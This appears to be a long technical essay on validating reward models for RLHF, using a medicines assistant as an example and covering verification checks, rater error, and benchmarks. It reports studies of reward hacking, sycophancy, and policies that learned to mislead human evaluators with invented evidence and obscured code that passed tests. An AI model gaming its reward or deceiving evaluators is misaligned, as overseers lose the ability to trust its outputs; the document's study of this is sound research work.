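| Refusal | Declining a dangerous request scores well, and declining an ordinary one scores badly | High | Incomplete: high benchmark scores, but few prompts like these |
| Flattery | Correcting a user's mistaken belief scores above agreeing with it | Uncertain, so treated as high | Inadequate: known bias towards agreement |
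| Length | Padding earns nothing, and a necessary warning costs nothing | Medium | Inadequate: preferences differ substantially from people's |

No row has enough evidence yet. Admitted uncertainty and flattery have the largest gaps, so the developer should probably test them first. Flattery is "uncertain" because the developer doesn't know how often people's questions contain a mistaken belief, such as that antibiotics cure colds. Reading a few hundred real questions would give a rough estimate with little effort.

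Fixing the behaviour in one row can also affect the others, so a developer has to test them again after each fix. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that made reward models depend less on length. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar with medical and science questions. They trained policies with rewards from language models that checked each answer against a rubric. On medical questions, a weaker checker agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9 percent of criteria before training. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. With a checker that agreed with the panel 92.1 percent of the time, that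 share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

Even with a stronger checker, judges who did not use the rubric preferred the original model's answers. Training had made the answers more complete but less correct and less concise. The judges were AI models too, so they may share some blind spots, but the result is a good reason to give completeness its own row in the ranking table. Trucano and colleagues expect such revisions because the first version of a table is often largely subjective. Oberkampf and colleagues say the people who build a model should write the table with those who will rely on it. At Sandia, this uncovered requirements that nobody had recognized. For the medicines assistant, that means involving pharmacists and perhaps some patients.

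### How much risk does the use carry?

According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI models rates two parts of model risk, influence and consequence, and combines them in a grid. For a reward, influence can mean how much the policy's final behaviour depends on the score, given the other rewards, the amount of optimization and the later checks. Consequence is the harm that would follow if the policy learned what the reward wrongly favours. The combined ratings below are one reasonable choice.

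| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low influence** | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |
| **Medium influence** | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| **High influence** | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |

A wrong answer about a drug interaction could put someone in hospital, so the consequence is high for any use of the medicines reward, but the reward model's influence varies by use. If it only decides which of four drafts a pharmacist reads and edits first, its influence is low and the risk is medium. If it picks the best of four answers and that answer goes straight to the consumer, its influence is at least medium and the risk is high. If it is the main reward in the planned training run, its influence and the risk are both high.

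The last two uses get the same rating but need different evidence. People can judge a sample of best-of-4 selections in advance, but the training run also requires a search for exploitable errors. The grid helps decide how much evidence to collect, and the type of use determines what kind. For this reward, a smaller role could mean a shorter run or more answers reviewed by pharmacists.

### Can anyone list the uses of a general assistant?

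A general assistant gets questions about tax, grief, chemistry and football. Any list of its uses will be incomplete, so a context-of-use statement seems impossible to write.

However, the reward has a narrower use than the assistant. In most runs, the developer has the training prompts in a file before training begins and can sort and count them. But nobody can list the policy's future responses, and that problem is just as serious for an assistant that discusses only medicines.

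The objection is stronger when applied to what the policy learns. A policy that learns to flatter people about their medicines may also flatter them about their business plans, even though the reward's statement doesn't cover business. Approving the reward for one set of prompts doesn't predict how the policy will behave on others, so the checks after training have to cover a wider range of prompts than the statement does.

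For a reward meant to cover general conversation, a developer could write a statement for each large group of prompts, with shared entries for the starting policy and the optimizer. The developer can use real conversations to see which groups matter. *RewardBench 2* took about 70 percent of its prompts from people's chats with language models. Prompts that fit no group would count as "uncertain" in the ranking table, and so as highly important until someone examines them.

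When engineers can't list every event, they also sort conditions by type. Oberkampf and colleagues describe three categories used in nuclear weapons work: normal, abnormal and hostile. For the medicines assistant, a normal prompt might ask whether to take a tablet with food. In an abnormal prompt, a frightened person might confuse two drugs with similar names. In a hostile one, a user might pretend to be a nurse to find out a lethal dose. Testing all three types within each group covers a wide range of situations without requiring a list of every topic.

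This is expensive, since a developer with fifty groups of prompts may need qualified raters for many of them. If a group has no qualified raters, the developer can leave its prompts out of training against this reward until some are available.

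## Does the reward model do what its specification says?

A developer can run many checks of a reward model against its specification without collecting new human judgements. These checks, called verification, should come first because a bug can distort every later comparison with human judgement.

### What counts as the specification?

The table lists the documents, data and settings that make up a reward model's specification, with a check for each. The list is adapted from engineering practice and is not an established standard.

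| Part | What it determines | A check that needs no new judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling guide | What raters should prefer | Search the labels for choices that plainly break a written rule |
| Data | Which prompts, responses and choices the model learns from | Count the rows before and after processing, and look for test items in the training data |
| Loss | How choices become scores | Calculate the penalty by hand for a few comparisons |
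| Input format | How the prompt and response reach the model | Read back the exact tokens for short and long examples |
| Stated invariances | Which changes should not affect the ranking | Make those changes and compare the rankings |
| Combination rule | How several rewards become one | Recalculate some totals by hand |

The labelling guide is rarely complete. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI study, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked workers to pick the most positive and happy of four continuations of a story. The guide told workers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, but they also learned from about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labelled, so the written instructions did not fully define the task. Where a guide does state a clear rule, a program can often test the data against it. Here, a keyword search could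 have found sexually explicit continuations that workers had chosen despite the rule.

### Does a higher score mean a better response?

The simplest serious error is a reversed sign. Ziegler and colleagues made a code change that flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy earned more for continuations that people liked less. This alone would normally have led to gibberish, but the bug also reversed the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only after training had finished. They later suggested letting any labeler stop a run, as Toyota's factory workers can stop a production line by pulling a cord.

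Testing the reward model alone can miss a bug like this, because the sign may flip in the code that passes scores to the optimizer. The developer should therefore test the number that the optimizer receives. A dozen response pairs in which one is obviously better would expose a reversed reward within minutes. The KL penalty needs a separate test. If the current policy makes a response more likely than the reference policy does, raising $\beta$ should lower that response's total reward.

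A developer who reuses someone else's model can also get the direction wrong, because some published models produce a cost, for which a higher number means a worse response. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, an undated newsletter article by maintainers of RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, describes one such model. It gave the preferred responses an average cost of 3.61 and the rejected ones 3.77.

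### Faults in shared software

Many developers train with open-source libraries, so a fault in one library can affect many projects. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) lists the most popular reinforcement-learning libraries by GitHub stars. In October 2026, verl had about 24,000 stars and TRL about 20,000. Several other packages build on TRL, including Unsloth, which had 78,000.

The Interconnects article documents several faults in models from about 2023 and 2024. A user first noticed that one model's agreement with the preference labels in a public dataset rose from 43 to 48 percent when the model scored three examples at a time instead of one. The maintainers then gave a different model five copies of the same text, and its scores ranged from −1.98 to −2.74. The software for that type of model did not handle groups of inputs correctly and gave no warning.

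Another fault affected long inputs. The software reads the score at a special token that marks the end of the text. One model's tokenizer cut off the end of long inputs and didn't add this token back, even though the maintainers had turned on the setting for it, so the software had no proper place to read the score. Many published reward models also had several outputs when they should have had one.

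The wrong chat template can be harder to notice. A chat template is the set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Using the wrong one lowered the cost model's average score for preferred responses from about 3.6 to 2.7 but changed its agreement with the labels by only one or two percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would probably have missed the error.

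TRL has since removed one of these traps. According to its documentation page *reward trainer*, the library now sets the number of outputs to one, and developers cannot override this. Other traps remain. If the developer does not choose a padding token, which fills out short texts to a common length, TRL may use the end token instead, and the code then has to distinguish a real ending from filler. Developers who use LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, must also list the layer that produces the score among the parts to save. A simple test is to save the model, reload it and check that it gives a hundred fixed responses the same scores as before.

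### Repeatability and scale

Oberkampf and Trucano (2007), in *Verification and Validation Benchmarks*, expect software to give repeatable results on specified hardware, with specified compilers and libraries. Large neural networks only approximate this, because computers round numbers and the rounding can depend on how many inputs they process together. Interconnects tested a strong, correctly implemented reward model on 985 comparisons. The model agreed with the dataset's label on 753 when scoring one at a time and on 764 when scoring 20 at a time. Interconnects considers an error of 1 to 3 percent unavoidable on most such results, so a one-point lead on a benchmark may not show that one model is better than another.

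Rounding changes the ranking only when two scores are close, but this can happen often in training, such as when all eight responses to a prompt are about equally good. Some training methods divide by the spread of the scores within the group, which magnifies small differences. A developer can rescore the same responses several times on the training hardware and compare the typical change in a response's score with the typical gap between the scores of different responses to one prompt.

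The random seed needs a similar test. It sets the order of the training data and the starting values of the layer that produces the score. If changing only the seed changes how the reward model scores a kind of response, the specification and data have not determined how to score it.

The scale of the reward model's scores matters because it affects the relative strength of the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted their scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original language model's responses. In the earlier example with $\beta = 1$, the best policy chose response $A$ 77 percent of the time. If a mistake made the scores three times as large, that policy would choose $A$ 97 percent of the time, even though the reward model's ranking accuracy would be the same.

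### Can the training code recover a known rule?

Even when each of these parts works, the whole process may fail to learn what the labels contain. To test that, a developer needs a case where the right answer is known. Engineers have the same need, but equations with exact solutions usually describe very simple situations. They therefore use the method of manufactured solutions, choosing the answer first and then changing the equation to fit it.

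Suppose a program solves $du/dt = -u$, which describes decay. An engineer picks an arbitrary answer, $u = t^2$. Its rate of change is $2t$, but the equation requires $-t^2$, so the engineer adds the difference to the right-hand side:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -u + 2t + t^2$$

If $u$ starts at zero, the exact solution is now $t^2$. At $t = 3$ the program should give 9, apart from a small error that shrinks with shorter time steps. The solution doesn't have to describe a real physical system, because the test checks only the program. Oberkampf and Trucano recommend solutions that make as many terms of the equation as possible nonzero, so that the test covers those terms. They also cite a study in which three commercial fluid-dynamics programs did poorly on relatively simple verification problems, which shocked some people but not them.

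A developer can generate a reward model's training labels from a known rule. The developer scores each response with the rule, and a simulated rater uses the scores to choose between responses. The developer then trains a reward model on these choices with the usual code and uses new responses to check whether it has learned the rule.

Ziegler and colleagues ran a version of this test on their whole training process. Their rule was a small classifier, trained on Amazon reviews, that scored how positive a text sounded. The simulated rater always picked the continuation with the highest score. A policy trained with 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices scored nearly as well under the rule as one trained on it directly. Because they knew the rule, they could also estimate the best possible policy at a given KL divergence. Their policies fell well short of it after two million training samples, but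 longer training closed most of the gap.

If a simulated rater always picks the response with the higher score, the reward model can learn the order of the responses but not the size of the gaps between their scores, because widening the gaps keeps lowering the training loss. Testing the gaps too requires a rater that chooses at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. If the rule gives $A$ 2.0 and $B$ 0.8, as in the earlier example, the reward model should learn a gap of about 1.2. A gap near −1.2 suggests reversed labels. A gap near zero may mean that the model never received the relevant part of the response.

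The rule should depend on every part of the input that matters, so that the test can reveal a fault in how any of them is handled. For the medicines assistant, a rule could award one point for a warning in the last sentence, which would expose truncation, and another for using a fact from an early turn of the conversation. A failed test does not always mean there is a bug, since the rule may be too hard to learn or the labels too few, so it is sensible to start with an easy rule and plenty of labels.

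### Does rewording change the ranking?

Engineers also check symmetries, for example that a solution does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Similarly, rewording two responses without changing their meaning should not change which one the reward model scores higher.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied this test to ten leading reward models. They altered pairs of responses from RewardBench in 28 ways. Some changes followed fixed templates, such as adding ten quotation marks to each side of a text. Others imitated ordinary variation, including paraphrases and typing errors, and some were specific to code, mathematics or safety. They compared rankings because extra quotation marks, for example, can reasonably lower a score but should affect both responses alike.

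All ten models became less accurate when Wu and colleagues tested them on RewardBench examples altered in 28 ways. The clearest case was mathematics, where every correct answer in the original benchmark appeared in a box and every wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent, apparently because it had relied partly on the box. The most accurate of the seven models that output only a number lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes.

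Some of the changes are unlikely in practice, such as labelling each line of correct code "bad". In a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves, ordinary paraphrasing lowered accuracy less, by 5 to 12 percentage points depending on the category, compared with 9 to 22 points for the other changes. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so a few may have changed the meaning.

Later models have the same weakness. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on sets of four responses, with three wordings of each prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which *Rufus-Air* used as its training reward, was the most accurate model that output only a number. It gave the same ranking under all three wordings 58 percent of the time. A much larger general-purpose model did so 16 percent of the time when it ranked all four responses at once, and 40 percent when it scored each separately.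 The measure is strict, since swapping third and fourth place counts as a failure.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reversed the preferences of four reward models by repeatedly rewriting the words that most affected their scores. Because the method searched for failures, it shows that such rewordings exist but not how common they are. Searches for overrated responses use similar methods.

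A developer can make a reward model more consistent by training it to be. Wu and colleagues added a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently:

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the human rating, $\tilde{y}$ the paraphrase and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. On difficult conversations, training with the penalty roughly halved the average loss of accuracy across all the changes, from 16.6 to 8.7 points, although training used only paraphrases. The loss from paraphrasing barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, but accuracy on the original pairs also fell, from 70.6 to 66.4 percent. In best-of-64 selection and related tests, an AI judge preferred the more consistent model's results in up to 59 percent of cases.

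Averaging scores over several paraphrases is an alternative to training for consistency. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tried both methods on reward models that judge robots from images and a written instruction. Averaging helped only partly and required extra scoring each time, while training for consistency gave substantial improvements without the extra scoring.

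A reward model that gives every response the same score would pass any rewording test, so the developer should also test changes that alter the meaning. Replacing "5 mg" with "five milligrams" should not change the ranking, but replacing it with "50 mg" should lower the score if 5 mg is the correct dose.

### Do several rewards combine as intended?

The weights in a combined reward can be misleading when its parts have different scales. The medicines example gave helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and agreement with the drug label a weight of 0.3, so helpfulness appears to count twice as much. But suppose helpfulness scores range from −8 to 8, while label agreement is either 0 or 1. Contradicting the label then lowers the reward by 0.3, and the policy can make that up by raising its helpfulness score by only 0.5.

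Weights taken from another project may not fit a new reward model. Wu and colleagues used reward models that rated each response on five qualities, and combined the ratings with weights that an earlier team had used for a 70-billion-parameter model. If the new ratings have a different spread, the same weights produce a different balance among the qualities. *Rufus-Air* subtracted a penalty proportional to length from its learned score. With such a penalty, a developer should calculate how many extra tokens it takes to cancel a one-point gain in the learned score.

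Fixed penalties also need to be checked against the distribution of learned scores. Ziegler and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any story continuation without a full stop in roughly the right place. Their learned scores initially had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 16 percent of the original model's continuations would have scored below −1, so leaving out the full stop would have raised their reward to −1. This may have done no harm, since training raises most scores well above −1, but a hand calculation would reveal the incentive in advance.

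The developer can test a reward that combines several signals by changing one signal at a time and checking that the total changes by the right amount. Pairs of answers on which the signals disagree are also useful, such as a charming answer with the wrong dose and a dull, correct one. The developer should repeat these tests after adding a signal, because a new signal can weaken an older one, as OpenAI found in 2025.

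### A correct implementation of the wrong specification

None of these tests shows that people would agree with the scores. In Ziegler and colleagues' recovery test, the training process could learn the rule of the review classifier that served as a simulated rater, but people did not much like the results. They preferred continuations from a policy trained on real human choices in 77 percent of cases.

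The same study found a similar problem with real raters. The guide for rating summaries included a rule to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The trained policies copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. Workers preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96 percent of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84 percent for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some workers were checking mainly for copied text, as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. A reward model that reproduced those choices perfectly would have met its specification and still taught the policy to copy.

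## How trustworthy are the human judgements it is checked against?

The people whose judgements a reward model is checked against can be wrong, as were the workers who preferred copied summaries, so a developer needs to estimate how often this happens. The developer can correct statistically for random errors, such as a tired rater's slip, but biases that many raters share can make a bad reward model look good.

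### Correcting for random mistakes

Suppose each comparison has a right answer. Let $t$ be the share of comparisons on which the reward model picks the better response, and $e$ the share on which the human label is wrong. With only two responses to choose from, the reward model agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the measured accuracy $a$ is

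$$a = t(1-e) + (1-t)e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{a-e}{1-2e}$$

If a reward model agrees with the human labels 72 percent of the time ($a = 0.72$) and 20 percent of those labels are wrong ($e = 0.20$), the model's true accuracy is $0.52/0.60$, or about 0.87. Even a perfect reward model would agree with these labels only 80 percent of the time.

A developer can estimate the error rate $e$ by collecting two judgements of the same pair. If the judgements' errors are independent, the two agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. That matches an error rate of 0.20, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. They again preferred only 17 of the 29 responses they had first called "slightly better", so the researchers tested models only on strong preferences.

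An estimate from 75 comparisons is rough. The underlying rate of agreement could plausibly lie anywhere between 57 and 79 percent, which corresponds to error rates from 0.31 down to 0.12. A measured accuracy of 72 percent would then imply a true accuracy of 79 percent at the lower error rate and an impossible 108 percent at the higher one. People may also repeat the same mistake, which makes them look more reliable than they are. A developer should therefore report the measured accuracy alongside any corrected figure.

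Collecting more judgements is safer than relying on the correction. If three raters are each wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10 percent of the time. With five raters, that falls to about 6 percent.

### How often do people agree?

Agreement between annotators was nearly 80 percent on 300 samples in *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data. Experts do not necessarily agree more often. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements in which 186 physicians decided whether a medical answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases, and most cases had only two graders.

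Raw agreement can overstate reliability when one label is rare. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed on whether answers were correct 80 to 89 percent of the time, depending on which model had written them. Only about 14 percent of one model's answers were correct, and two people who each marked 14 percent of answers as correct at random would agree on 76 percent of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.56 to 0.66.

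Agreement also depends on how close the responses are in quality. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed experts only the two best reports for each question, because a model learns little from obviously unequal pairs. Experts will probably disagree more about closely matched pairs than about random ones. A developer should therefore estimate $e$ on the same kind of pairs that will be used to test the reward model.

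### When raters share a mistake

The correction fails if the reward model has learned the raters' mistakes. Let $b$ be the share of comparisons on which the label and the reward model are both wrong. Without assuming independence, true accuracy is

$$t = a + e - 2b$$

If a reward model agrees with 72 percent of human labels and 20 percent of those labels are wrong, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 52 percent, if it repeats all the labelling mistakes, to 92 percent, if it repeats none.

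One shared bias is a preference for confident answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive responses were and found that people preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted their judgements of errors, and they gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall preferences.

The evidence is mixed on whether an answer's length sways human judges. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied on length and the number of references, and merged many separate criteria into a few general impressions. But *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect of length in 12,249 comparisons in which researchers judged answers to scientific questions. These judges preferred fewer citations overall, but from a wider range of sources. Users in *Search Arena* (2025) preferred answers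 with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones. The tasks also differed, so the judges' expertise may not explain all of the difference.

Flattery may bias models' judgements more than people's. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people chose the more flattering of two answers about half the time, while language-model judges chose it 75 to 85 percent of the time. The flattery was excessive agreement and praise, such as telling users how insightful their question was. Agreeing with a false belief is more serious. For *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer, then generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score for 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

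Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters could cause this bias by favouring answers that seem supportive or by sharing the user's misconception. In the second case, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. They conjecture that independent labellers would reduce it, but did not test this.

### The experiment on misled evaluators

Training a policy can also make people's judgements of its outputs less accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with questions about long passages and with programming problems. For the reading task, they trained a policy to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. They used two reward models in separate runs, one fitted to judgements of such arguments and the other to general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs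 that passed the two easiest tests, a simple rule that imitated how people checked programs.

Thirty-five paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about the passages, and 10 paid students had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether a response came from the policy before or after training. They approved responses from after training 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the policies' correctness had barely improved.

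| Task and reward | Wrong responses accepted, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The trained reading policy invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, to support wrong answers. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent about as much time as before, so carelessness does not explain the change.

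In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined that paper's code and found serious problems with the training setup. The code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, although the passages averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward a persuasive argument but had no way to check it.

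Chandna and colleagues repeated the run with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they removed the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming policy.

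Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said training software often truncates text, and that they withheld the passage because real raters lack time to check long documents.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people, but better evidence that a policy can learn to persuade when neither it nor its reward can check the facts. It also shows that three minutes was too short for a reliable judgement, since people accepted more than 40 percent of the wrong answers to the reading questions even before the policy was trained.

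The error rate $e$ can also change as the policy changes. In the run with the task-specific reward, the evaluators' error rate rose from 43 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than a coin toss. An error rate estimated on the reference policy's responses may be much too low for responses the policy produces later.

### What does a helpfulness score measure?

Raters can be consistent and still judge the wrong thing. Social scientists use the term "construct validity" for how well a score captures the idea it is meant to represent. Systematic error makes a measurement less valid, while random error makes it less reliable. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies the concept of construct validity to language models that judge text.

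Several of these aspects of validity can be tested for "helpfulness" in the medicines assistant. One test is whether the judgement covers everything that makes an answer helpful. A rater who chooses quickly may notice clear writing but not that a warning is missing. Another is whether different measures agree, such as pharmacists' ratings and consumers' ability to explain the correct dose after reading the answer. A developer should also check whether the score is measuring something else, for example by adding polite filler and seeing whether ratings rise. The most demanding test is whether higher-rated answers lead people to use their medicines more safely.

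Agreement between raters can't replace these tests. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which people and ChatGPT read transcripts of speed dates and rated romantic attraction. The researchers knew which couples had exchanged contact details. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with people's at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated with that outcome at only about 0.12. Both people and ChatGPT took negative words as signs of rejection, although those words weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. A developer who checked the model only against the human raters would have overestimated how well it detected attraction.

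### Choosing a referent

No single referent covers every part of helpfulness. The table compares five, and its last column lists a possible role for each in the medicines example.

| Referent | Main advantage | Main weakness | Possible role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Many judgements at low cost | Often cannot check facts | Clarity and tone |
| Experts with time and sources | Can find false or missing information | Expensive, and still disagree | Accuracy and usefulness |
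| Verified outcomes | Do not depend on impressions | Cover only what someone can verify | Doses and listed interactions |
| Delayed user outcomes | Closest to real benefit | Slow, with many other causes | Whether people followed the advice correctly |
| Language models as judges | Fast and cheap | May share the reward model's biases | Criteria on which experts have checked them |

There is reason to be cautious about crowd workers' judgements. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recounts that in machine translation these matched experts' judgements so poorly that some automatic measures did better. Experts also need enough time and reference material to judge well. A pharmacist with one minute and no reference book may miss an error that a careful crowd worker with the drug label would find.

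Judging answers by their delayed outcomes avoids favouring those that only seem good at first, but the outcomes are hard to interpret. Someone may recover despite bad advice, or ignore good advice. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating hindsight instead of waiting for it. The simulation may get the consequences wrong, so it needs validation too.

Language-model judges have improved, but unevenly. In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' *SciArena* (2025), the best judge matched researchers' preferences between scientific answers only 65.1 percent of the time. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports much better results on some medical tasks, including one set of cases where Claude agreed with physicians 82 percent of the time and physicians agreed with each other 77 percent of the time. But no general-purpose model matched physicians' agreement on all five tasks. GPT-5 gave the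 highest scores of three leading judges on one set of cases, but scored another set 15 points lower than physicians did.

Language models used as judges may agree because they share habits. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90 percent of the time, more often than people did. Hou and colleagues found that two of their four model judges strongly preferred longer answers, a preference the human researchers did not show. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, recommends checking a model judge against physicians on each criterion separately. It cites a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

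### Why the validation judgements must be independent

If the same raters supply the training labels and the validation labels, the reward model can learn their mistakes and then score well in validation by repeating them. Using new raters for validation helps only if they don't make the same mistakes. If they follow the same instructions, under the same time limit and without access to sources, they may still prefer the same confidently stated errors.

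The people who validate the reward model should therefore work differently from those who labelled the training data. They should have sources and enough time to use them, but should not see the earlier labels or the reward model's scores. They should not have written the prompts they judge, in case Shapira and colleagues' conjecture is right. If a language model produced some of the training labels, neither that model nor its close relatives should supply the judgements the reward model is checked against.

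A small expert sample can reveal shared mistakes in a large, cheap dataset. Suppose pharmacists carefully judge 400 of the pairs that crowd workers have already labelled. They find that the crowd's label is wrong on 80 pairs, and that the reward model makes the same mistake on 50 of those. With 72 percent measured accuracy, independent errors would produce only about 11 shared mistakes. True accuracy on this sample is

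$$0.72 + 0.20 - 2 \times \frac{50}{400} = 0.67$$

That is far below the 87 percent from the simple correction. The pharmacists may be wrong on some pairs too, but their errors are less likely to match the crowd's. Reading the 50 shared mistakes may also show what caused them, such as a confident tone or a missing warning.

### What if there is no right answer?

The arithmetic so far assumes that one response is better, but people who want a short answer and people who want a thorough one can disagree without either being wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the family of reward models that *Rufus-Air* draws on, concludes that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined or non-universal" even when annotators follow a structured procedure. On this view, there is no single correct judgement to check a reward model against for these preferences, and calling the minority's labels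 "noise" hides a choice about whose preferences count.

The objection is right about some disagreements, but better questions can remove others. In Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis, missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Even so, these problems explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, and differences in how strict the physicians were also explained little. Most of the variation was specific to individual cases and remained unexplained.

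Narrower criteria can also help. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gave annotators an explicit criterion for each comparison instead of asking which response was better overall. The project still discarded 15 percent of its samples because annotators could not agree. That may be reasonable when building a benchmark, but the results then don't cover contested cases. Developers who do the same should report how many cases they removed and what those cases had in common.

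Asking raters the same questions again can help separate noise from differences in values. If two raters disagree but each makes the same choice a week later, they probably want different things. If their choices often change, much of the disagreement is noise.

Another reply is that developers can check the reward model's probabilities against the division of opinion itself. If 60 percent of people prefer the short answer, a good reward model should predict 60 percent. But optimization does not preserve these splits, as the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$ showed. With the same settings, a 60 percent preference for the short answer leads the policy to give it about 98 percent of the time, so the 40 percent who prefer the other answer almost never get it.

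A developer can measure agreement separately for each group and, where possible, let users choose the kind of answer they want. When one policy has to serve everyone, someone must still decide whose preferences take priority. The statement of use for the medicines assistant gives priority to pharmacists' preferences. Patients may have good reason to object if pharmacists favour thorough answers that most people don't finish reading.

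## Does accuracy on held-out comparisons predict the outcome of training?

Developers usually validate a reward model by reporting its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the better response the higher score. Accuracy is easy to measure, and public leaderboards rank reward models by it. Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N selection fairly well. The evidence for reinforcement learning is weaker and more mixed, partly because training many policies takes a lot of compute and few teams have done it.

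### What the benchmarks measure

*RewardBench 2* gives a reward model four responses to most prompts, one right and three wrong, so guessing scores 25 percent. The prompts fall into six groups, and Malik and colleagues built each group differently. For factual questions, they told language models to add subtle errors to some responses, and kept a response only if two model judges agreed on whether it was accurate. For precise instructions, a program checked whether each response complied. For a group called "focus", they slightly altered the prompt before generating the wrong responses, so those responses missed the point of the original. A group called "ties" has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

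The overall score is an unweighted average of the six group scores, so the 160 precise-instruction prompts count as much as the 495 focus prompts. A score of 66 percent on 160 prompts has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences in scores on that group mean little.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a second benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, which has two parts. One contains 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The other uses five existing tests with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics and coding. For each prompt in these tests, it includes 32 responses from the same language model, so the reward model has to distinguish that model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, as it would during training.

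Frick and colleagues also used the 32 responses to test best-of-N selection, plotting how often the selected answer was correct as N rose from 1 to 32. On the coding problems, many reward models chose correct answers less often once N passed some value, an early sign of overoptimization that a single accuracy figure would not show.

### From benchmark scores to better responses

Malik and colleagues tested whether *RewardBench 2* scores predict best-of-N results. They had 113 reward models each choose from 16 responses per prompt, all generated by the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with average best-of-N results across seven standard tests.

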